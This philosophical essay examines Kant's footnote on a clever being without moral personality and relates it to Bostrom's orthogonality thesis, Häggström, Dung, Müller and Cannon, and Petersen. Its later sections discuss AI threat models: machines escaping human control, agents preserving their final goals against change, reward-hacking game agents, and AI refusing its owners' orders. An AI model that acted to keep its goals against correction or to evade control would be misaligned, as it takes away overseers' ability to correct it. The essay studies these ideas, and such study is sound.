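Kant attached the footnote to his account of three predispositions in human nature, which he called animality, humanity and personality. Suppose a man at dinner wants the last piece of pie. His desire comes from animality, which includes hunger and other drives that require no reason. Humanity is practical reason in the service of incentives such as hunger. It lets him work out that he would enjoy the pie more after a walk, and it also makes him care whether the other guests think him greedy. Personality is the capacity to treat respect for the moral law as a sufficient incentive by itself. It lets him leave the pie for a guest who has had none because that is fair, even if nobody would notice him eating it.

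The being in the footnote has humanity without personality. Kant did not think that any human being was like this. He called all three predispositions "original", meaning that no human being could exist without them, and he said that people can misuse the first two but cannot get rid of any. Kant would say that a man who claims never to have noticed a moral law can still respond to it.

In another footnote, Kant distinguished zero from a negative value, a distinction he later applied to virtue and vice. It shows how such a being would differ from a bad person. The moral law is an incentive for human beings, so people who act against it must have set some other incentive against it, and the result is negative. If the law were no incentive for us, our failure to follow it would only be zero. Suppose the sand-counter and a lifeguard who doesn't want to get wet both watch the swimmer drown. If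 the sand-counter lacks personality, then on Kant's account the lifeguard is evil and the sand-counter is merely not good.

### Whether Kant contradicted himself

Kahn (2013) says in *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of ‘Humanity’* that some commentators have called the footnote Kant's worst mistake. ("RGV, AA 06:26n" is the scholarly reference for the footnote.) Kahn takes their argument from Allen Wood and finds similar reasoning in Korsgaard.

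1. A being with humanity can set ends and organise them.
2. To do this, it must be able to compare the value of different ends.
3. To compare their value, it must be aware of standards of value.
4. Morality is the foundation of all such standards.
5. So a being with humanity can recognise and respond to morality, which means that it also has personality.

Wood, in *Kantian Ethics* (2008), reaches the same conclusion more directly. Setting an end is a free act, because no inclination can force anyone to adopt its object as an end. Kant also held that whoever is free in this negative sense has the positive freedom to give herself laws. Wood therefore thinks that humanity and personality necessarily go together. Korsgaard, in *Valuing Our Humanity*, recalls an early paper in which she called humanity, understood as the capacity to determine our ends through rational choice, "the unconditioned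 condition of all value". Kahn quotes her as saying that humanity, "completed and perfected, becomes personality". If personality is only humanity perfected, it is hard to see how the cleverest being in the world could lack it entirely.

The fourth step of the longer argument is doubtful, because the sand-counter can rank beaches by how many grains they hold, a standard that doesn't depend on morality. Wood could reply that ranking things is not the same as judging them good. He argues that someone who sets an end accepts that she ought to take the means whether or not she feels like it. For example, a student who has decided to learn Greek thinks she ought to revise her verbs even on an evening when she would rather do something else. Wood thinks she thereby treats her own reason as an authority on what is good.

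But the sand-counter may do nothing like this. It may want to count, see what counting requires, and do it. If so, it does not set ends in Wood's sense, and his argument does not apply to it.

This is close to Kahn's answer. He points out that Kant used "humanity" in several ways. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* it is the power to set ends, in the *Groundwork* it seems to include natural talents as well, and in the *Critique of Practical Reason* it is interchangeable with "personality". But in the passage with the footnote, Kant wrote that the reason involved in humanity is "subservient to other incentives". Kahn concludes that "humanity" there means only instrumental reason, which finds means to ends that desire supplies. A being with only instrumental reason would not be free even in the negative sense, so it would not be an exception to the rule that every free being is subject to the moral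 law.

A passage later in the same part of the *Religion* supports Kahn. Kant wrote there that it would be self-contradictory to think of oneself as free and yet exempt from the moral law. This is the claim he is supposed to have given up in the footnote. He is unlikely to have abandoned it and then repeated it a few pages later.

Kahn's account of what "humanity" means may be a little too narrow. The being in the footnote not only looks for means but also works out which combination of satisfactions would be greatest. Similarly, a tourist with one free afternoon who wants both to see the cathedral and to swim might choose the swim because the day is hot. In a sense she has settled on an end, but only by comparing one desire with another. Kahn could broaden his definition to include this kind of prudence and keep the rest of his argument, since the being would still be using reason to satisfy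 incentives that reason did not produce.

Kahn also suggests why Kant wrote the footnote. He distinguishes what is rationally necessary from what is logically necessary. Someone who believes that it is Tuesday, and that the library closes on Tuesdays, would be irrational to believe that the library is open, but she could still believe it, because people can hold inconsistent beliefs. Similarly, Kahn argues, Kant thought that we cannot rationally believe that we are not free, although it is logically possible that we are not. We might all be "mere Humean beings" whose apparent choices are only the workings of a mechanism. On this reading, Kant was reminding his readers how little anyone can know about freedom.

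Kant certainly believed that we cannot have theoretical knowledge of our freedom. But he is less likely to have written the footnote to raise a doubt about human beings, because he ended it by saying that the moral law informs us that we are free and accountable. He seems to have been contrasting us with a being that lacks this information.

Wood and Kahn disagree less than it first appears. Wood concedes that we could conceive of setting ends as a merely mechanical process, as Kant thought of the instinctive behaviour of animals, and claims only that his own interpretation is more reasonable. So he could accept that a being might pursue aims mechanically and very cleverly, and Kahn accepts that a being that freely sets ends is subject to the moral law. They now disagree mostly about whether Kant should have used the word "humanity" for the mechanical kind of cleverness.

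Kahn's reading does not remove every difficulty. In the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that even people who are only judging, like the juror with the headache, must see themselves as free. The cleverest being in the world also makes judgements, for instance that a bridge will bear its weight, so by the same reasoning it must see itself as free when it judges. To keep the footnote, Kant has to say that a being can be free in forming beliefs without being free in choosing what to do. That distinction is sensible, but it means he cannot conclude that the moral law binds a being just because the being can reason about the world.

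### A nation of devils

Kant's best-known remark about intelligence without morality comes from *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he wrote that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of setting up a state, if only they had understanding. These devils need only be selfish, unlike devils in the sense he had used in the *Religion*, who would oppose the moral law for the sake of opposing it. Each needs laws to protect him and wants the others to obey, but secretly intends to exempt himself. They must design a constitution under which their selfish aims hold one another in check, so that they behave in public as if they had no bad intentions.

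Suppose some devils share a harbour, and each wants the others to pay for dredging it. They can appoint a collector, let any devil inspect the accounts, and shut anyone who does not pay out of the harbour. Every devil will then pay, because each would rather pay than lose the harbour. Martin, who never lies because liars have to keep their stories consistent, would be a model citizen there.

The devils have not become fairer. If one of them learns to forge receipts that no inspector could detect, the intelligence that led him to pay now gives him a reason to stop paying. The arrangement also works only because they need the harbour and can punish one another. The sand-counter needs nothing from anyone, so it would have no reason to join such a state. If nobody could restrain it, it would also have no reason to obey the laws. Kant's remark shows that intelligent beings can live together peacefully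 without being moral, but only when peace serves their purposes.

Geiger, in *Humanity and Personality*, uses a related point against Korsgaard. A merchant who thinks she is justified in pursuing her ends must admit that other people have an equal claim to pursue theirs, and she should accept limits that leave everyone as much freedom as possible. But Geiger argues that this gives us only what Kant called the state of right, a system of equal outward freedom, and does not make anyone else's ends matter to her. In Geiger's view, the formula of humanity tells us to make the humanity of rational beings our end precisely because we assume that they also have personality, a distinct rational capacity.

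If that is correct, the footnote also affects what we owe to a being that reasons only about means. The formula of humanity would not protect the sand-counter merely because it is clever. Wood would extend the formula to every being that sets ends according to reason, but he might not include the sand-counter if it only calculates.

### The holy will

Kant observed that the Greek and Latin words for virtue signify courage, and so presuppose an enemy. A holy will has no such enemy, because no desire could lead it away from the moral law, so it is not virtuous in this sense. Similarly, someone who has never wanted a drink shows little strength of character by staying sober.

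In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant ascribed holiness to a supreme intelligence that he described as all-sufficient. Its holiness seems to depend more on its lack of needs than on its intelligence, so it doesn't seem to follow that any sufficiently intelligent being would be good. In Kant's example, a man whose prince orders him to give false evidence on pain of death already knows what he ought to do. He is tempted because he wants to live, not because he has reasoned badly. If he became much more intelligent, he would still want to live, and he might become better at justifying the lie.

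A being can have no needs and still lack a holy will. The sand-counter has only one basic aim, so it never struggles with itself, even when it passes the drowning swimmer. A holy will would save her with the same lack of struggle, because nothing tempts it to act against the moral law. The sand-counter feels no conflict because the law does not move it at all.

### Which rational beings the moral law binds

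Kant often wrote that the moral law holds for all rational beings. Given the footnote, he can only mean all beings whose reason can by itself move them to act. He had already restricted the argument of the *Groundwork* to rational beings with a will, or practical reason. Korsgaard (2024) says in *How We Can Be Free* that Kant never doubted that the categorical imperative is a principle of practical reason, but wondered how pure practical reason can motivate us. If pure practical reason could not motivate a being, then for that being the categorical imperative would at most describe how some other beings ought to act.

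Kant's claim is now only that the moral law binds every being it can move. This still has consequences that a Humean would reject, even if a critic might call it trivial. Anna has the capacity to act from respect for the law, so it binds her even if she cares about nothing except Paul's downfall, and however seldom she has used that capacity. The claim no longer covers beings that never had the capacity, however well they reason.

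Beings that reason only about means would be hard to identify. Kant thought that people cannot observe one another's maxims, or always even their own, and one of his devils might behave impeccably for years. He said that, as far as we can see, having reason does not guarantee having pure practical reason, but he did not prove that a very intelligent being could lack it. Kahn allows that purely instrumental reason might be impossible, in which case anything able to reason about means could also respond to the moral law. Kant did not argue for this in the footnote.

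If the sand-counter can ask whether it ought to be counting at all, the moral law binds it, however strongly it wants to count. If it can ask only how to count faster, Kant would have no grounds for blaming it when the swimmer drowns, though the people on the beach would still have good reason to keep it away from the water.

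## Whether Kant's claim contradicts the independence of intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined an AI much like the sand-counter, whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He also imagined one that calculates digits of pi for ever and another that tries to maximise the number of paperclips. He thought a machine with a simple goal like these would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

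In writing on AI, a final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He pictured the two as perpendicular axes on a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

Kant's claim seems to leave part of this graph empty. If reason forbids an agent to care only about sand, we might expect an agent that reasons extremely well to care about other things too. But a goal can be contrary to reason without being impossible, and the skills Bostrom had in mind may not include everything Kant meant by "reason".

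### What the thesis claims

By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is roughly instrumental rationality. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Parfit, for example, thought a man who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would be irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, but says such a man could still be intelligent, since he could predict and plan superbly while lacking some sensitivity to reasons that a fully rational person would have.

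John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), objected that this was a "dubious definitional game". He suspected that anyone very skilled at prediction and planning could not maintain the indifference. His suspicion has some force against the man as Parfit described him, since a good planner would want to stop paying to move his operation back and forth. But the man could also stop by becoming indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays too, like Street's Indy, and skill in planning would then give him no reason to change.

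Bostrom accepted some weak constraints on the thesis. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. To count as a system's goal, something also has to be connected with the system's decisions, which takes some processing power. And a system that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as impressing people who want the agent to be less efficient. Others are too complicated to use, since an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly act intelligently. Armstrong therefore defends the narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's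 intelligence. This thesis is about which agents could exist, and does not imply that a given agent's goals could change freely as it became more intelligent.

One of Armstrong's arguments uses an "oracle", a superintelligent system that does nothing except answer questions accurately. Suppose we connect an oracle to a much less intelligent machine whose goal is to count sand. The machine asks the oracle what would result from each of its options and takes the one that would get the most sand counted. Together they make up a superintelligent sand-counter, so anyone who denies that such a system could exist has to explain why nobody could build an oracle or connect it to the machine. A Kantian can accept that the combined system could exist and say that it never adopts a maxim, so the categorical imperative has nothing to test.

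Neither author claims that all goals are equally easy to build into a machine. Bostrom says in a note that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings might still be difficult.

### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

Bostrom thought that the Humean theory of motivation would support his thesis by blocking an objection. The objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have true beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it good motives. This objection fails if beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire.

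He also argued that the thesis does not presuppose the Humean theory. Suppose the theory is false, so that believing it ought to rescue a swimmer would by itself give a sand-counting machine some motivation to rescue her. Bostrom describes three ways in which the machine might still go on counting:

- It might have a standing desire to count that was strong enough to override the new motivation.
- It might be extremely intelligent and never form the belief.
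- It might be so unlike us that it had nothing resembling beliefs or desires, and yet still work effectively towards a complete count.

Danaher found all three unconvincing. He thought that if moral beliefs can motivate at all, they would do so very strongly, since they give people decisive reasons. He also thought that a more intelligent agent would have more accurate beliefs, including moral ones. He thought the suggestion about an alien mind only restated the thesis, because Bostrom adds that it works if someone could build such a mind to pursue any given goal. That criticism is fair, since the dispute is about whether someone could build such a mind.

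Bostrom's other two suggestions are more convincing, and Kant's own examples support them. The man whose prince orders him to give false evidence may recognise a decisive reason to refuse and still give in because he wants to live. Kant also described an intelligent agent that never forms the belief. In the *Religion*, his most rational being in the world never suspects that there is a moral law.

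### Forbidden goals and impossible goals

Kant's claim applies to final goals in Bostrom's sense, at least those of agents that choose their ends. Kant judged maxims and ends, and a final goal is something a system acts to achieve, rather than just an intrinsic desire. Anna might refuse for years to act on her desire that Paul suffer. If she starts to work towards his suffering for its own sake, it becomes her final goal and also her end, which Kant would condemn.

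Kant required all rational agents to adopt other people's happiness as an end, but otherwise left them a good deal of choice about their goals. An agent could satisfy him by devoting itself to the piano, to botany, or even to counting grains of sand, if it stopped to rescue drowning swimmers. Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the orthogonality thesis might fail for systems that people design. There could be large categories of goals that no superintelligence could have, which he calls "incompleteness", or every superintelligence could have one of a small set of goals, which he calls "convergence". Even if every machine did exactly what Kant required, the result would look more like incompleteness than convergence.

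Kant's claim is about what agents ought to do, and agents can fail to do what they ought, just as people steal even though the law forbids it. Whether his claim contradicts the independence of intelligence and goals depends on what "intelligence" means and on what the independence thesis says about a forbidden goal, such as making people suffer. The thesis could mean that an intelligent agent could have the goal, that intelligence does not make the goal much less likely, or that an intelligent agent could have the goal without violating any requirement of reason. The table shows where Kant's claim conflicts with each of these.

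| Meaning of "intelligence" | The forbidden goal is possible | Intelligence does not make it much less likely | The goal is rationally permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental skill | No conflict: a skilful planner can disobey the moral law or be unaware of it | No conflict: Kant's claim predicts nothing from skill alone | Conflict if the agent can act from respect for the law; otherwise none |
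| Full rationality | Conflict: a fully rational agent does whatever reason requires | Conflict: no fully rational agent would have the goal | Conflict: reason forbids the goal |
| General understanding, including moral knowledge | No conflict: people knowingly do wrong | Unclear: knowing the law may bring a motive to obey it, but not always obedience | Conflict if the agent can act from respect for the law; otherwise none |

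Bostrom's thesis belongs in the top left cell, where it does not conflict with Kant's claim. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, likewise presents the thesis as a description of which minds could exist, and says it implies nothing about how things ought to be. So someone can accept both the orthogonality thesis and everything Kant said about the authority of the moral law.

The conflicts in the row for full rationality are real, but they follow from the definition. A fully rational agent is defined as one that does everything reason requires, so if reason forbids cruelty, no fully rational agent is cruel. This does not tell us whether anyone could build a cruel machine that outwits us. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a machine that could build Dyson spheres, vast structures that would capture the energy of a star, but only wanted paperclips. Defining "intelligent" to exclude that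 machine because of its goal would not make it less powerful.

### Whether intelligence makes good goals likelier

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers considered what Hume's and Kant's views imply about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. On Hume's view, he wrote, a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. On Kant's view, a fully rational system would be fully moral, so if intelligence also correlates with rationality, we could expect a "morality explosion" along with the intelligence explosion. Chalmers also saw a disadvantage in this, since later systems might reject the values their designers had tried to give them.

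He leaned towards Hume but was not certain. He also pointed out that intelligence and rationality might be distinct, and that Kant may have used "rationality" to mean something that already includes morality.

The correlations would have to be strong for the optimistic argument to work. Let r be the correlation between intelligence and rationality, and s the correlation between rationality and morality. These guarantee a positive correlation between intelligence and morality only if r² + s² is greater than 1. If r and s are both 0.7, which is high by the standards of psychology, the sum is 0.98, and intelligence and morality might not be correlated at all. Kant's claim also concerns only perfect rationality, so a machine could become much more rational in most respects and still fall short in the respect that matters morally.

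Armstrong mentions that distinguished scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and that a few did real evil. These examples show that great intelligence does not guarantee goodness in beings Kant thought were bound by the moral law. Because they are hand-picked, we cannot infer from them whether intelligence and goodness are correlated among humans, let alone among machines.

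In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion, which draws on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. If Railton is right, it might be hard to remove a system's ethical responsiveness without damaging its general intelligence. Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be better than anyone has ever been at working out what it ought to do, and still not care about the answers.

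This is a good reply to anyone who infers good goals from skill in ethics. It is less clearly an answer to Railton, because being "responsive" to someone's pain seems to involve more than describing it correctly. To answer him, we need evidence that broad competence can develop without moral concern.

Dung finds some support for the independence of intelligence and goals in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get as much as it can of a reward specified by its designers. Systems can learn to pursue more or less any reward, including a badly specified one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because doing so collects points. Dung takes the reward to fix the system's final goal, and takes the system's intelligence to be its skill at getting the reward, so the two look independent. But these skills are narrow, and Dung leaves open whether training on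 just any reward could teach a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living organisms because both served survival and growth, so it is unrealistic to imagine them as absolutely separate. This may be a reason to doubt that intelligent systems will have arbitrary goals. But it gives little support to Kant, because the values it ties to intelligence are survival and growth, and even Kant's nation of devils wanted to survive.

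### Häggström's three conditions

Superintelligence is usually defined as intelligence that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is surely one of them. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that warnings of disaster rely on two different notions of intelligence. A machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence. A machine with general intelligence could think about ethics, and might see that killing everyone to make paperclips would be wrong.

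The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that the warning needs only instrumental intelligence. He considers a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing all human beings would break the Ten Commandments, but this discovery need not affect what it does.

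Müller and Cannon wonder why the machine's insight would stop short of moral truths. Häggström answers that greater intelligence makes a proposition easier to accept only if the proposition is true. A cleverer machine is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins would be the same, and a clever machine will not believe it. Häggström recognises that this reading of "better" takes for granted that nothing is good independently of an agent's goals. He therefore asks what would follow if there were an objective morality, returning to a question he had raised in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). He concludes that a superintelligence would have to be moral if three conditions held:

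1. **Moral realism:** there is an objectively true morality.
2. **Knowability:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. **Internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows the true morality is compelled to act on it.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it holds but thinks we should give it some probability, which would make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out.

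His internalist condition is stronger than the moral internalism that philosophers usually discuss, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be morally required has some motivation to do it. Even this weaker view is controversial. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of moral judgements, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

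Some motivation to act morally may also not be enough to make someone do so. Anna might sincerely judge that she ought to clear Paul's name, feel some pull towards doing so, and still keep quiet out of malice. Dung accepts for the sake of argument that sincere moral judgement always motivates, but denies that a superintelligence must therefore be moral. He does not rely on the gap between motivation and action, or on weaker forms of internalism.

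Dung points out that internalism is a claim about when a state of mind counts as a moral judgement. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound advice, yet have no inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Internalists do not deny that such a person could exist, but they say that she is not really making moral judgements when she says "ought", perhaps because she only means what other people call obligatory. Similarly, if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

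The reply leaves Häggström's conditions intact but makes them hard to satisfy together. If knowing the true morality includes caring about it, high intelligence may not be enough for knowing it. But a system may know it without caring if knowledge requires only getting the answers right. Yudkowsky considers the view that what is right must, by definition, motivate anyone who understands it, and says that this would contradict the orthogonality thesis outright. Someone who holds this view can say that the paperclip machine does not truly understand rightness, however accurately it predicts what people will say about right and wrong. But then the machine apparently does not need that understanding to do everything it wants.

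### Whether this reply meets a Kantian

Häggström's conditions describe a moral truth that an agent first discovers and then has to be moved by. Kant thought instead that the moral law is a requirement of reason itself, so someone who disregards it acts against her own reason. A Kantian can therefore accept what Dung says about the word "judgement" and still hold that the superintelligence is irrational.

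Dung comes closest to this position when he mentions conditional internalism. On one version, a person who judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it if she is practically rational. Dung replies that a superintelligence might not satisfy this condition. A Kantian may doubt this reply, because Kant wrote in the preface to the *Groundwork* that practical and theoretical reason must in the end be the same reason, differing only in how we apply it. If so, it might be a mistake to imagine a machine that reasons perfectly about physics, engineering and human psychology but lacks practical rationality.

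Kant seems to have imagined a being that reasons well but cannot respond to the moral law in his footnote in the *Religion*, so he cannot have thought that the unity of reason obviously ruled it out. But suppose he was wrong, and planning well across many subjects requires the ability to respond to the moral law. The law would then bind every superintelligence, but a superintelligence could still disobey it, as people do. To infer obedience, a Kantian would also have to claim that more intelligent agents give the law priority more often. Kant thought that even the best people put self-love first, and he did not suggest that more intelligent people do this less often.

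Dung says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent must have certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. A Kantian might look for such an argument in constitutivism. Armstrong notes that András Kornai, who has written on AI and morality, took Gewirth's argument as a starting point. If Gewirth was right, a machine that ignores other agents' freedom and well-being contradicts itself.

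But contradicting oneself about rights need not make one worse at counting sand. An engineer may have inconsistent opinions about free will and still design sound bridges. The contradiction would weaken the machine only if it spread to the machine's beliefs about the beach, the weather and the people who might stop it, and Gewirth's argument gives no reason to think it would. Dung's reply therefore succeeds against a Kantian who predicts that a superintelligence will be good, but it does not show that a superintelligence with a cruel goal would be fully rational.

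Some recent work applies Kant's ethics to AI without making this prediction. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act on suitable goals or values, and Chaly (2024) uses Kant's ethics to ask what people working on it are trying to align those systems to. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, argues that alignment is possible within a Kantian framework even if AI systems are not moral agents. For example, someone might build a machine that checks its plans against the formula of universal law and rejects lying promises. The machine would conform to Kant's principle because its designers chose it. If they had chosen another principle, the machine would have followed that one just as reliably, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

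### What rational agents might converge on

In *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, the philosopher Tim Mulgan argued that Humeans are not the only ones with reason to worry. Even if Kantians are right to expect very rational machines to come to share certain values, he argued, they should not assume that we would be safe. His argument is roughly as follows.

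1. A superintelligence can reliably benefit us only if it understands from the inside what it is like to have goals, experiences and relationships that can go well or badly.
2. So a reliably friendly superintelligence must be a rational agent, and not just an efficient machine.
3. If Kantians are right, the values of rational agents converge.
4. They may converge on something that has no place for human beings.

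Mulgan, for example, suggests that every rational agent wants knowledge, because knowledge helps it achieve its goals. In trying to understand the universe, superintelligences might discover a God or a cosmic purpose and give up their earlier goals to serve it. We might not matter to this God. Machines designed to be friendly could then reluctantly disregard our interests, and we might be worse off than if we had never tried to make them friendly.

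The inference from reliable friendliness to rational agency is questionable. A machine might learn which treatments relieve pain from millions of patients' reports without knowing what pain is like. But Mulgan's main point does not depend on this inference. It is that we could know rational agents would come to agree without knowing what they would agree about.

Häggström recalls a grimmer possibility from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Hedonistic utilitarianism tells us to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If it is the true morality, a perfectly moral superintelligence might convert all available matter into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure. This would include the atoms in our bodies, because human brains produce pleasure inefficiently. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence would convert nearly all of the accessible universe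 but leave the Milky Way for us.

If rational agents converged on Kant's principle, they could do neither of these things. Under the formula of humanity, no amount of pleasure elsewhere would entitle a machine to use people as raw material. Nor could the machine set them aside for a cosmic purpose. Kant refused to base morality on God's will or any other purpose outside the agent's reason, and would have said that a God who demanded such a thing had no authority to do so. Mulgan's warning therefore applies to the general idea that rational agents' values converge, but not to convergence on the values Kant defended.

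A superintelligence might try to escape this conclusion by claiming that we are too stupid to count. Mulgan compares the gap between its intelligence and ours to the gap between the cleverest human and a worm. But on Kant's account, people have dignity because they can set ends and act on the moral law, however well they do either. He gave a brilliant person no more dignity than a dull one, so a machine's greater intelligence would not raise its status above ours. The protection is less certain for newborns and people with severe dementia, and Kantians have long disagreed about how the formula covers them.

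People would get no special treatment under the moral law, even those it clearly covers. If a billion machines could act from respect for the law, each would have the same standing as a human being, and people would be one group among many with claims on land and energy. The duty to help others is also imperfect, so a superintelligence that helped us sometimes and spent the rest of its time on mathematics might be doing nothing wrong, even if we had hoped it would cure cancer.

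It might also refuse to do what we told it. *Against Coercion* (2026) presents a similar consequence of moral realism: if a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will align with objective values whether or not its designers want it to. This does not follow from realism alone, for the same reason that Häggström needed two further conditions. But it fairly describes what success would look like on Kant's view. A machine that gave the moral law priority would not help its owner deceive a lender, even if the owner had built it for that purpose. The formula of humanity would also forbid the owner to treat the machine merely as a means.

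## Whether an intelligent system would revise its final goals

People sometimes give up goals they once cared about more than anything. A man who has spent thirty years getting rich may think about his life and conclude that he wasted it. If a capable machine could do the same, one built to make paperclips might eventually adopt a better goal after reflection. The orthogonality thesis does not rule this out, because it implies that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist, but not that it would go on maximising paperclips.

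### Stepping back from a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether to continue it. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

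Müller and Cannon raise a problem for the fear that a chess computer would kill everyone to be sure of winning. A program that considers only moves on the board cannot consider killing anyone. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and notice, for instance, that people could cut off its electricity. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could notice this would not also notice that it should reflect on its goals.

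The example of the general does not support the argument much, because she gives up the battle for the sake of the war and so revises only a means. The chess computer takes electricity into account because it needs electricity to win. It is not arbitrary for a machine to consider everything relevant to its goal and be unmoved by the rest. The adult is a better example, but presumably cared about the child before the game began.

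Müller and Cannon list four reasons a superintelligence might keep pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but disinclined to. It might reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that we can, and the last because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He is unsure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. Humans seem to do so more than other animals, but he admits that expecting still more reflection from a machine would be a wild extrapolation. He thinks, however, that reflection would rarely lead to a change.

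### Judging a goal by its own standard

Suppose the sand-counter considers becoming a lifeguard. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and so far it cares only about how many grains it counts. It expects to count 1 billion grains this year if it keeps its goal, but perhaps only 10 million as a lifeguard, when the beach is quiet. It therefore keeps its goal. It might be glad of the change afterwards, but it has to decide while it still cares only about counting sand.

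Writers on AI think almost any agent would have the instrumental goal of keeping its final goals, because almost any final goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent keeps it. They call this goal integrity or goal preservation. In a summary of his paper, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If his goal changed, he might join the other side, which would be bad for the team he supports now.

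Dung distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it. Most people could learn Hungarian but never do, because nothing they care about requires it. A superintelligence might likewise be able to give up the goal of making paperclips but have no reason it cares about to do so.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine with the final goal of making paperclips could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to that. Häggström answered that if a machine did switch, its real final goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he was defending.

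A Kantian would object that the argument for goal preservation is circular, because it assumes that an agent can judge a proposed goal only by the goals it already has. That is true of the being in Kant's footnote that never suspects there is a moral law. But Kant thought that human beings can also ask whether an end is fit to have at all. The argument gives us good reason to expect stable goals in a system that reasons only about means, but it cannot show that every intelligent system reasons only about means.

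People do revise their final goals, and Dung offers two explanations of why machines might not. One is that human final goals are really basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which nobody revises. This seems to preserve the comparison between humans and machines by excluding every human goal that changes. The other is that an AI system may get its goals through a process independent of its reasoning, which may not be true of humans.

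Häggström thinks that people try out different aims partly because they do not know what they want, whereas a paperclip maximiser would know exactly. The nearest human equivalent he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. But a machine would know exactly what it wanted only if its goal were clear in the first place.

### Goals that need filling in

We know the sand-counter's goal because we stipulated it. A real machine would have to decide whether a crumb of shell is a grain of sand, and whether to count a grain again after it breaks in two. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, similarly asks whether paperclips would count if they were 20 nanometres long, if they would snap in use, or if nobody were left with any paper to clip. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so Petersen infers that a machine with a goal of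 any complexity would have to learn what its goal is.

It is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal. If a machine corrects its goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its final goal all along. If it has no further standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma" and returned to the problem in *Machines learning values* (2020).

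Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, because it is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to prefer good cheer to money, we could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better means to it. But "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists in is hardly different from choosing a new goal. Petersen argues that working out its goal in this way would lead a machine towards ethics.

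1. The machine has to make its goals and beliefs cohere, both now and over time, so it must cooperate with later versions of itself.
2. Software can copy itself and split, so there is no sharp line between a later version of the machine and a separate descendant. What unites them is a shared purpose, which Petersen calls a "teleological thread".
3. The thread also runs backwards. The machine's designers aimed it at something, so it should interpret its goal in the light of theirs. They wanted paperclips that people could use.
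4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either. The machine therefore looks for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals.
5. Doing this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The third step is the weakest. An agent has reason to make its successors share its goals, because they will then achieve more of what it wants. It has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Evolution, in a manner of speaking, designed human beings to have as many descendants as possible, yet people who understand this still use contraception. The machine would follow its designers' intentions only if it already cared about doing what they meant.

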